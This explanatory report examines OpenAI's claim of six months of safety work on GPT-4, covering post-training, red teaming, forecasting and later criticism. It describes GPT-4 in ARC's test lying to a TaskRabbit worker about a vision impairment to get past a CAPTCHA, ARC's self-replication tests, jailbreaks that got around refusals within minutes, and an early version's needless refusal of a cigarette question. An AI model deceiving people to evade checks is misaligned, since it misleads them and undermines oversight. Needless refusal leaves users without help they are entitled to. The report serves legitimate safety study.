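# OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 got six months of safety work before release

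## What OpenAI said, and what "finished training" meant

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, a San Francisco company with close ties to Microsoft, released it to the public on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI, the model finished training in August 2022, and the company then spent at least six months making it safer. OpenAI and others have cited those months as evidence that the company was cautious enough to hold back a finished product for half a year. But a newly trained language model is not yet something a customer can use, and OpenAI may have spent much of the time finishing the product. Reporters have also described commercial pressure inside the company, which makes it harder to accept the cautious explanation without further evidence.

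In this report, "the interval" means the period from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 to its release on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, came out in the middle of the interval, on 30 November 2022, and ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was much more capable. OpenAI reported in its announcement that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4 first, and software developers could join a waiting list.

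### The wordings

OpenAI made the claim in at least five documents and worded it differently each time. The longest version is in the *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The launch post and a product page have shorter versions. OpenAI published a policy statement, *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), on 5 April, three weeks after the release. On 11 October it published *OpenAI's technology explained* (2023), for readers with no technical background.

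| Document | OpenAI's words | What the words describe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, system card, introduction | "Since it finished training in August of 2022" | The start of testing and improvement |
| OpenAI, system card, on preparing the release | "iterating on GPT-4 and our deployment plan since early August" | Work on the model and on the release |
| OpenAI, system card, on competition | "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" | Work, with a motive attached |
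| OpenAI, launch post | "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4" | Work |
| OpenAI, product page | "We spent 6 months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned" | Work |
| OpenAI, 5 April 2023 | "more than 6 months working across the organization" | Work after training |
| OpenAI, 5 April 2023 | "we waited over 6 months to deploy GPT-4" | Holding the model back |
| OpenAI, 11 October 2023 | "we spent 6 months iterating on post-training" | A stage of training |

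Only one of these is a claim about waiting. If OpenAI waited six months, it could have released GPT-4 earlier and chose not to. But OpenAI could have spent six months working on the model without delaying its release. Similarly, a builder who puts up the frame of a house in August and hands over the keys in March has worked for seven months, including time spent installing smoke alarms, without delaying the handover.

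Both statements could also be true. If OpenAI had a version in November that customers would have paid for, and then spent until March testing it and fixing problems found in testing, it was both working on the model and delaying its release. Showing this would require the date on which a sellable version existed, which OpenAI did not give in any of the five documents.

The 5 April statement contains both wordings, several paragraphs apart. Near the top, OpenAI gave the months of work as an example of what it does before any release. Near the end, it wrote that it had waited "in order to better understand" the model's capabilities, benefits and risks, and that future systems might need longer. It then argued for global rules so that no developer "cuts corners to get ahead".

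In the system card's passage on competition, OpenAI described "acceleration risk", the danger that a release might speed up the race between companies and lower safety standards. It wrote that this worry was "one of the reasons" it spent six months on safety work before release. That implies the timing was at least partly a choice, but the worry could account for most of the six months or only a week.

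### Pre-training and post-training

Whether OpenAI had anything to hold back in August depends on what state the model was in, and understanding that requires knowing how companies make these systems.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI put the amount at trillions of words and wrote that a single run can occupy a supercomputer for months. The result is a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. OpenAI gives the example of a request to "write a story about a princess". The GPT-4 base model usually continues the request as if it were unfinished text, perhaps with "about a princess who loves horses", instead of writing the story. It also has no safeguards against producing hateful or violent material.

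Post-training trains the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's system card describes how the company applied it to GPT-4. First, people write sample answers to various prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank these from best to worst. The developer uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much a typical rater would like an answer. Finally, the reward model scores the main model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to produce more of the kind that score well.

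RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers that the developer tells raters to favour. Favouring clear, complete answers makes the model more useful, and favouring refusals to explain how to build a bomb makes it safer. Both use the same procedure and often the same training run. OpenAI wrote that it uses RLHF to teach instruction-following, reduce inaccurate content and add safety features. A period of RLHF is therefore hard to classify as either "safety work" or "product work".

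OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mostly from pre-training. RLHF did not improve the model's exam results, and without active effort it made them worse. But the base model needed carefully constructed prompts "to even know that it should answer the questions". On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better after it. So at the end of pre-training, OpenAI had a model with most of GPT-4's abilities but little of the behaviour of the released product.

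### What had finished in August

"Finished training" most plausibly means that pre-training had finished, though OpenAI did not say so in the system card. The phrase is odd because in the next paragraph OpenAI described RLHF as the second of two stages in training such models. Read literally, a model that finished training in August had already been through both.

That cannot be true of the version OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote in the system card that, to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, it collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them in training the reward model. ChatGPT had no public users before 30 November 2022, so this part of GPT-4's training must have happened in the last fifteen weeks before the release, three months or more after the model had supposedly finished training. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it used outside experts' findings to "retrain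 the model to be safer", and it began recruiting those experts only in August.

Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team and worked on GPT-4, told *Fortune* around the launch that OpenAI had spent about six months after pre-training fine-tuning the model to be safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). This is the clearest contemporary statement that the six months came after pre-training. By October, OpenAI itself described the six months as time spent "iterating on post-training". The results it listed include refusals and better factual accuracy, but also a conversational manner and better performance in languages with little training text, such as Icelandic.

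OpenAI may have had a rough conversational version of GPT-4 quite early in the interval. The system card compares GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had tuned only to follow instructions, with GPT-4-launch, the version it prepared for release. OpenAI explained that it left the base model out of the comparison because the outside experts had found it hard to use for their tests. Those experts worked with early versions, including GPT-4-early. If some of them started in August or September, a version that could hold a conversation probably existed by about then, and "finished training" might even include a first light round of instruction tuning. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not date GPT-4-early. The released model went on training well after August either way, but an early conversational version would strengthen the case that OpenAI had something it could have shipped, at least in crude form.

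Either way, the six months include the post-training that any chat model needs. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that the RLHF behind the TruthfulQA gain was the same process it had used with GPT-3.5. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have had to do some version of it. OpenAI did more than the minimum, including outside testing and an extra training signal for refusals, but it never published how much time each kind of work took. The "six months of safety work" therefore included some safety work, some product work, and a fair amount that was both.

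### Eight months, then six

After the launch, a reader copied the system card's passage on competition into an online discussion, where it read "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". The later text gives the figure as six months. That sentence now has a footnote in which OpenAI says it "began certain safety workstreams even earlier", such as safety tests on earlier checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through its training).

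The reader probably did not miscopy the figure, because the rest of the copied passage matches the later text almost word for word. The footnote numbers are also weak evidence that OpenAI changed it. A footnote about forecasters, one sentence further on, is number 25 in the reader's copy and number 26 in the later text, as one would expect if OpenAI had added a footnote just before it when it changed the figure.

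The date of the change is less certain. The system card is part of GPT-4's technical report, which OpenAI posted to a public archive on 15 March 2023 and revised on 16 March, 27 March and 19 December 2023, and again in March 2024. The copy of the card that has "six months" also thanks an engineer, Shane Jones, for reporting a flaw involving DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI released in autumn 2023, so that copy dates from then or later. But the figure could have been changed as early as the first revision, two days after GPT-4's release. The comment attached to the latest version of the report mentions corrections to the author list and an added citation, but not the change to the figure. The card doesn't explain the change either, so there is no good basis for attributing a motive.

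At launch, OpenAI gave two figures, eight months in the system card and six in the launch post. Willison (2023), a software developer who keeps a public log of quotations, copied the post's "6 months" sentence on 14 March, the day it was published. The edit to the system card therefore brought it into line with a figure OpenAI had already published.

Which figure fits the dates? OpenAI never named the day in August on which training finished, so the interval has a shortest and a longest possible length:

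- From 31 August 2022 to 14 March 2023 is 195 days, or about six and a half months.
- From 1 August 2022 to 14 March 2023 is 225 days, or about seven and a half months.

"More than 6 months" is correct for every day in August. A plain "6 months" is a little low and passes as a round number. The phrase "since early August" points towards the longer end, though a company can start planning a release before training is over. (Microsoft had also put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine some weeks before 14 March, which shortens the wait for anyone who counts that as the release.)

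The time between the end of training and the release on 14 March 2023 was less than eight full months, which would have begun on 14 July 2022, at least two weeks before training finished. The figure of eight is possible only if it counts both August and March as whole months or includes work from before August. Besides the tests on earlier checkpoints, OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it had been trying to make GPT-4 safer "from the beginning of training", partly by filtering the pre-training text. Including those efforts makes the safety work longer than any of the published figures. It doesn't lengthen the delay before release, because OpenAI was still pre-training the model until August and had no finished model to release.

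## What was done to GPT-4 between August 2022 and March 2023

OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it said the model finished training. One of the first was a customer, Nathan Labenz, whose company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), he described how OpenAI emailed him that month to offer a preview of an unnamed model, on which it wanted Waymark's feedback. The email praised the model's writing and coding and encouraged him to look for new product ideas. Within hours he was using it instead of a search engine.

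Labenz identified this model as GPT-4-early, the instruction-tuned version for which OpenAI never gave a date. If he is right, a version that could hold a useful conversation existed in August, and OpenAI was already collecting customer feedback on it. By his account, it had no safeguards and would help with any request, no matter how vile.

### The outside experts

In the same month, OpenAI began recruiting experts for "red teaming", deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses. It eventually engaged more than 50 people from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. They used early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with safeguards still in development.

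The weapons specialists put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, though its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use. The cybersecurity testers found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

For *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the experts who tested GPT-4. She reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that OpenAI paid most of her interviewees about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that suggests a total of 500 to 2,000 hours. The upper figure is about what one full-time employee works in a year, and at $100 an hour it would have cost $200,000.

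This rough calculation leaves out OpenAI's own staff and at least one extreme case. Labenz, who joined the red team after his customer preview, wrote that he worked on it unpaid for 80 hours a week over two months. That comes to about 700 hours, more than the low estimate for the entire group.

OpenAI acknowledged that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, it used more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*.

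### Retraining the model

OpenAI used the experts' findings to decide what to train next. After testers got an early version to give instructions for making dangerous chemicals, OpenAI collected more training examples of refusals to such requests. It also built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, so it could compare successive versions of the model without waiting for a person to probe each one.

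Much of the retraining was RLHF, which used a reward model trained on human rankings. The rankings left gaps where OpenAI's instructions to its raters were unclear, so the resulting model could give advice on committing a crime or refuse an innocent question.

To fill these gaps, OpenAI added a second source of reward, which it called a rule-based reward model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the example of a user who asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 refused, on the grounds that cigarettes are harmful. The rubric method could correct this as follows:

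1. OpenAI puts the question into a set of prompts that it knows to be safe.
2. The version of GPT-4 in training writes an answer.
3. Another copy of GPT-4, acting as a classifier, receives the answer together with a human-written rubric. The rubric works like a multiple-choice test. In a simplified version, the options are a refusal in the style OpenAI wants, an evasive refusal, an answer with forbidden content, and a safe answer.
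4. The classifier picks an option. Because the question is in the safe set, a safe answer earns a reward and a refusal does not, so training makes the model more likely to answer such questions.

For prompts that OpenAI knows to be harmful, it rewards the refusal instead. The later version of GPT-4 answered the cigarette question with a warning about smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free sales. OpenAI didn't say how much of that change came from the rubric. The real rubrics were more detailed than this. One that OpenAI published has 18 options and, for example, separates a bare apology from a refusal that gives reasons.

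OpenAI also had the model rewrite forbidden requests into near-identical harmless ones, then used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 answered them. This trained it on borderline cases. OpenAI later published a fuller study of the method, called rule-based rewards. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study found that the method made models about as safe as human feedback did, with fewer mistaken refusals.

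The rubric work wasn't needed to sell a chat model, but half of its purpose was to stop the model from annoying people with needless refusals, which a product team would also want.

To reduce false statements, OpenAI had GPT-4 check its own answers. The model answered a question about a supplied text, listed anything it had made up, and rewrote the answer without those parts. It then checked the new answer and could repeat the process up to five times. OpenAI added the resulting pairs of worse and better answers to the reward model's training data.

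Some of the work was outside the model. OpenAI trained classifiers to detect new kinds of misuse and added them to its monitoring. It sped up this work by using GPT-4 to find ambiguities in the written definitions of forbidden content and to label examples. Human reviewers checked the classifiers' decisions, and users who repeatedly broke the rules could get a warning, a suspension or a ban. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn at *Fortune* that monitoring was one reason the company thought it appropriate to release a model it knew was flawed.

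### What the testers thought of it

Many of the experts Murgia interviewed said OpenAI's assessment was rigorous. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity, though he still found social biases. Several security testers, including Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, saw the answers become considerably safer over the months. Kahn told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that she had spent about 10 hours testing, mostly on a "non-safety" version. She considered the exercise worthwhile but exploratory.

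Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, told Murgia that the model stereotyped marginalised groups even in its later versions, and that it invented more names and events in Farsi than in English. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted far more robust evaluations before anyone connected such models to the internet. In *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, told Marketplace that developers should also help public institutions defend themselves before a release.

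These opinions conflict less than they seem to. Sap and Lauren Kahn were mostly judging whether OpenAI had improved the model. Hendrycks and Ovadya were asking whether this kind of testing is enough for a technology that millions of people will use, and nobody had set a standard for that. NIST, the US government's standards institute, had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* that the framework set no threshold for acceptable risk.

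Labenz wrote that the red team had only about 30 members. The system card's figure of more than 50 may include people who joined later or worked separately. He also wrote that half of the team was barely engaged and that most members had little skill at prompting a language model. OpenAI gave them little guidance. Late in his two months of testing, OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse all unsafe requests. The model refused the bluntest ones, but Labenz got around the refusals within minutes.

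He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the benefits would far outweigh the harm. He also said that the model was nowhere near under control, and that a more powerful successor might be too dangerous to release without better safeguards. When he asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, OpenAI's staff wouldn't say.

Friends in AI safety research advised the tester to speak to a board member of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI. He told the story on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours replayed the recording on its own show. He recalled that the board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns. Meanwhile, OpenAI learned of his conversations from another tester and removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. The board member then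 wrote to say that he was reportedly guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would stay inside the company.

OpenAI's known replies to Labenz were private, and he is the source for them. During the testing, staff told him that he did not have the final version and that the company had plans it could not share. After ChatGPT launched, he wrote to OpenAI that ChatGPT's safeguards were far better than anything he had seen on the red team, and OpenAI answered that more was coming. It later told him that it had learned a lot from this first exercise and would do some things differently. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote publicly that their teams "did a great deal of work" to release GPT-4 safely. That statement, reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, was a general reply to critics and did not address Labenz.

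His account is one man's memory, published a year after the events, and he warned that his recollection of the board member's words may have shifted with retelling. He does not seem to have been motivated by a grudge, since he went on to praise OpenAI's later safety work at length. The larger limitation is that he stopped testing around the end of October, more than four months before the release, and by his own description saw only an early part of the process. His account is therefore fairly good evidence that the red team was weak in its first two months, but it provides little evidence about what OpenAI did afterwards.

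During the red teaming, Labenz reported that the model would play a criminal who tricks people into revealing personal information, even when the prompt explicitly said that this was a crime. According to Labenz, the same prompt worked on the launch version and on every update until November 2023. OpenAI therefore had a report of at least one flagrant failure and released the model without fixing it.

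### The Alignment Research Center and the last tests

OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running on its own by acquiring money and computing power and making copies of itself. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested it on parts of this problem, such as setting up another language model on a new server.

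In the best-known test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC still concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves.

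That result is limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), as a determined misuser with a stolen copy might, and never had the final version. OpenAI wrote that the final version could take in more text at once and in some cases solved problems better, and that weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions in ARC's tests. OpenAI accepted that judging the final version, GPT-4-launch, reliably would require new experiments with that model and with fine-tuning, but released it without them. The Federation of American Scientists quoted ARC as calling its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons".

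OpenAI dated its internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch to 10 March 2023, four days before the release. That left very little time to retrain the model and test it again, so if OpenAI had found a serious new problem, it would probably have had to choose between postponing the launch and going ahead anyway. But OpenAI had already tested several similar versions, so it was unlikely to be starting from nothing on 10 March.

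### What the safety figures compare

OpenAI published several measurements of the finished model. The second column below gives GPT-4's result, and the third gives the model OpenAI compared it with.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-4's result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to requests for disallowed content | 82% less often | GPT-3.5 |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
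| Producing toxic text on a public set of prompts | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding false claims about the world | 19 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented details when working from a supplied text | 29 percentage points higher | Latest GPT-3.5 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions | About 60%, against 30% | "An earlier version" |

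The 82% figure is a reduction relative to GPT-3.5, not the share of forbidden requests that GPT-4 refused. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 out of 100 such requests (an invented number), GPT-4 would have answered about 7.

These are large improvements for anyone switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They are much less informative about what OpenAI achieved between August and March, because the two models already differed before that work began. OpenAI had settled GPT-4's size and pre-training data by August, and Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI researcher, told Kahn that the increases in both seemed to explain part of the model's gain in accuracy.

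Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch on the same tests would isolate the effect of the later work. OpenAI published pairs of answers from the two, and the early version helps with requests that the launch version refuses. But OpenAI said it chose these examples to illustrate particular risks, so they cannot show how often the behaviour changed. Some of the launch version's answers were also bad. For example, when asked for a program to rate attractiveness by race and gender, it wrote one and added a disclaimer.

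OpenAI did publish a few comparisons between versions of GPT-4. One is probably the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rejects popular myths, although OpenAI did not say which earlier version scored 30%. Another showed that post-training made the model's calibration significantly worse. The pre-trained model OpenAI had in August was well calibrated. When it put 80% confidence in an answer, it was right about 80% of the time.

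### Making the model more useful

The improvements that ARC's versions lacked are the clearest sign that OpenAI was also making GPT-4 more capable in these months. A longer context lets a customer paste in a longer contract or a larger program, but it doesn't make a model refuse dangerous requests. The technical report's credits list separate teams for long context, image input and coding ability, but give no dates, and some of that work must have come before August.

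Ryan Lowe, the alignment co-lead, told Kahn that the six months of fine-tuning were for both safety and ease of use, and that some of the feedback came from ChatGPT users. Kahn saw a commercial advantage in this, because a popular chatbot gives its owner training data that rivals can't easily match. OpenAI also measured GPT-4's general appeal by showing human raters answers to 5,214 prompts from its users, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of the prompts, and to the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo on 61.1%.

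OpenAI was also working with other companies before the launch, and it wrote in the system card that its launch partners found GPT-4 easier to build applications with than GPT-3.5. One partner, Be My Eyes, makes an app for blind and partially sighted people. It used GPT-4 to build a "Virtual Volunteer" that identifies what is in front of a phone's camera and reads the description aloud, according to *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Image input was outside the scope of the system card, so the card's safety tests did not cover it.

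## Whether the wait shows caution

By early April 2023, OpenAI was under pressure from several directions. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI experts had signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Italy had banned ChatGPT over possible breaches of European data protection law, as Tech Monitor reported. On 5 April, OpenAI published the policy statement in which it wrote that it had "waited over 6 months". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), this was hours after President Joe Biden called on AI companies to take responsibility for the safety of their products.

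OpenAI did not mention the letter, but Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Opens Up Against AI Safety* presented the statement as a reply to it. If it was a reply, it did not address the signatories' request that developers stop training the next generation of models. OpenAI's six months came before the release of a model it had already trained, and a company could wait that long before every release while training a successor.

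Sam Altman cited the six months again on 16 May, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he said that OpenAI spent "over six months conducting extensive evaluations, external red teaming and dangerous capability testing". This list leaves out the work that made GPT-4 easier to use. Altman then suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some level of capability, so the six months served as an example of what a responsible company already did. He described the time spent on this work and did not mention a delay, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) reports that he said OpenAI "delayed" the release for more than six months.

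Some of the press had treated the six months as good practice from the start. *If your AI model is going to sell* (2023), an article from the month of the launch, held up GPT-4 as proof that safety work gives a company a competitive advantage. (The article quotes the technical report as saying "six months", which suggests that OpenAI had replaced the original "eight months" by the end of March.)

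For the wait to show that OpenAI was suitably cautious, four things have to be true:

1. OpenAI could have released GPT-4 earlier.
2. It decided not to.
3. Its reason was safety.
4. The time it took was enough for the risks involved.

A company can be sincerely cautious and still stop too soon, so the last condition could fail even if the other three hold.

### Could GPT-4 have come out sooner?

Caution probably delayed the release, though it's hard to know by how much. OpenAI had a version in August that Nathan Labenz preferred to a search engine, and by the end of October it had one that it expected to refuse unsafe requests. In November it released ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5, without publishing anything like GPT-4's system card. If OpenAI had applied the same standard to GPT-4, it could plausibly have released the model around the turn of the year.

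But a model that impresses a customer in a preview may be too slow, expensive or unreliable to sell to millions of people. OpenAI might also have lacked the computing power to serve them. The waiting list for developers at launch is as consistent with that shortage as with a deliberately gradual release. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, did not wait for the official launch on 14 March and used GPT-4 in Bing some weeks earlier. This is the only hard evidence that a version fit for the public existed before the launch, and it establishes a gap of weeks.

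The evidence is better that OpenAI regarded the release date as a choice. Before the launch, it asked outside forecasters how changing the timing would affect competition between AI developers. It would have had little reason to ask if it planned to release GPT-4 as soon as it was ready. But it could have regarded only the last month or two of the wait as optional.

### A mixed motive

The main objection to reading the wait as caution is that GPT-4 needed those months of post-training to become a usable product. On this view, OpenAI presented normal product development time as a sacrifice.

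OpenAI's defenders can reply that the same training makes a model both useful and safe. In its April statement, OpenAI wrote that safety and capabilities "should go hand in hand", and that its best safety work had come from its most capable models because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer. A model that doesn't reliably follow instructions won't reliably refuse when instructed to, so work that served customers can also have been real safety work.

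This reply seems right as a defence of the work, but it gives much less support to the claim about waiting, because safety work delays a release only if the company would otherwise have been ready. If turning GPT-4 into a product took six months and the red teaming, run alongside it, took three (both figures are invented), the red teaming did not delay the release, however good it was. If the product work had taken four months and the safety work six, safety would have cost OpenAI two months of sales. OpenAI has never published the figures that would distinguish these cases.

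OpenAI's stated reasons for the wait are also consistent with either caution or ordinary commercial preparation. Besides the risks, OpenAI wanted to understand GPT-4's capabilities and benefits, which a company would also want to know before a launch in order to sell the product.

### How much a wait can prove

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters what a less careful company would have done. In this example, 100 AI companies, 50 careful and 50 ordinary, have just finished pre-training models like GPT-4. A careful company has a 0.8 probability of waiting six months before release. An ordinary one has a 0.6 probability, since it also has to turn the model into a product.

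On average, 40 of the careful companies and 30 of the ordinary ones will wait. So if a company waited, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it is careful is 40 in 70, or about 57%. That is only slightly higher than the 50% chance before we knew it had waited.

Now suppose that an ordinary company would wait that long only one time in ten. Then 5 ordinary companies wait, along with the 40 careful ones, and the chance that a company that waits is careful rises to 40 in 45, or about 89%. The wait is still six months, but careful companies are now 8 times as likely as ordinary ones to wait that long, up from 1.33 times in the first case. The wait is strong evidence of caution only if an ordinary company would have released the model sooner.

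Nobody knows the real ratio for GPT-4, and it may well have changed during the interval. Before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had no rival with a popular chatbot, so it had relatively little to lose by waiting, and even an ordinary company might have taken its time. From December, other companies were hurrying to catch up, and OpenAI had more to lose with each further month. The wait from December to March is therefore probably better evidence of restraint than the wait from August to November. But ChatGPT also gave OpenAI a successful product to sell in the meantime and user feedback for training GPT-4, which made waiting easier.

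What OpenAI did with the time may be more informative than how long it took. An ordinary company has to do some RLHF, but it has less reason to ask the Alignment Research Center to test whether its model can copy itself onto other computers. If a careful company would arrange such a test with a probability of 0.6 and an ordinary one with a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 3. If the test and the wait are independent evidence, their ratios multiply to 4, and the chance that the company is careful rises from 57% to 80%.

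The article that praised GPT-4's competitive advantage complicates this. If safety work helps sell models, ordinary companies will do a good deal of it too, so doing it reveals less about a company's motives. The more the work helps sales, the less it shows that OpenAI gave something up for safety, though the public still gets the safer model.

### The forecasters and a further six months

OpenAI recruited its forecasters based on their results in forecasting competitions. It asked them to predict how changes in the timing, publicity and method of selling GPT-4 would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The system card reports that the forecasters predicted less acceleration if OpenAI delayed the release by another six months or launched GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

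OpenAI answered the second suggestion by writing that recent releases had shown the limits of a quiet launch, particularly when a system has new abilities that are easy for people to use. This seems to refer to ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no reason in the same passage for rejecting the longer delay.

OpenAI could have had good reasons not to delay GPT-4 for another six months. It did not publish the size of the predicted effect, and a tiny reduction in acceleration might not justify keeping a useful product from people for that long. The forecasters were asked about competition, not about all the benefits and drawbacks of a release. OpenAI also called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental. It did not say when the forecasts were made, so they may date from before ChatGPT started the race, when a delay could have prevented more acceleration.

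Even so, the finding is awkward for OpenAI, which gave acceleration risk as one of its reasons for waiting the first six months. It needs to explain why that concern was no longer enough to delay the release in March.

The closest OpenAI came to justifying the six months was a general argument in its April statement. It wrote that there is a limit to what it can learn in a laboratory, so it has to release systems gradually and learn from how people use and abuse them. It added that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. The argument has some merit, since answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false helped OpenAI make GPT-4 more accurate. But it is an argument for releasing early. To justify six months rather than two or twelve, OpenAI would need to explain how it weighs what it learns from a release against the harm a release can do. In the system card, it wrote only that its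 approach "balances" risk, useful applications and learning.

OpenAI conceded in the system card that its safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases", and ARC had not tested the final model. Those facts suggest that more than six months would have been useful. Whether the release was premature depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable, and if OpenAI set a threshold before the launch, it did not publish one. Without a known threshold, readers cannot tell from the length of the work whether any test result would have delayed the release.

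### Restraint as a signal

In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's launch, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how outsiders can judge claims like OpenAI's. It came out through CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time but wrote as a CSET researcher.

The paper is about "costly signals", statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. Talk is cheap for careful and careless companies alike, so a signal is more believable when a careless company would find it too expensive to copy. This is the same idea as the ratio in the calculation above. The authors described four kinds of cost:

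- A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment, and loses face if it breaks it.
- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, such as submitting to checks year after year.
- Reducible costs come at the beginning, but the sender can earn them back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

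The authors then compared OpenAI, which had published GPT-4's system card, with Anthropic, a rival developer that had held back its chatbot, Claude. They wrote that researchers interested in GPT-4's risks had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a wider sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They attributed this to ChatGPT. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", and customers were already using the underlying GPT-3.5, which is presumably why OpenAI saw no need for such detailed testing. But ChatGPT alarmed OpenAI's competitors. Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster, and the authors compared the result to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

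According to "Decoding Intentions", Anthropic held Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up possible revenue to avoid starting a rush to release AI products. The paper counts the lost revenue as an instalment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

The authors were judging the system card as a signal, not the six months, but their reasoning applies to the wait too. OpenAI said it was worried about acceleration, yet in the middle of the six months it released ChatGPT, the product that did most to speed up the competition. The worry may have been sincere, because OpenAI seems to have misjudged how much attention ChatGPT would get, but holding back GPT-4 did little to slow the race. The comparison with Anthropic also depends on when Claude was ready for customers, which matters as much as it does for GPT-4. A company that has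 yet to release a chatbot can easily describe an ordinary development period as restraint.

### The six months as a yardstick for later models

In April 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models and that future ones might need more than six months of safety work before release. This was a weak form of what *Decoding Intentions* calls tying hands, which means making a public commitment that is hard to back out of. Two years later, critics were holding OpenAI to the six-month figure.

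On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers feared OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on a financial news site, says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. They said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, with fewer resources than before. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said testing had normally taken months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* explicitly compared the shorter testing with GPT-4's six months, and quoted a current tester who called the change reckless. When a journalist later asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness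 Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks from its models.

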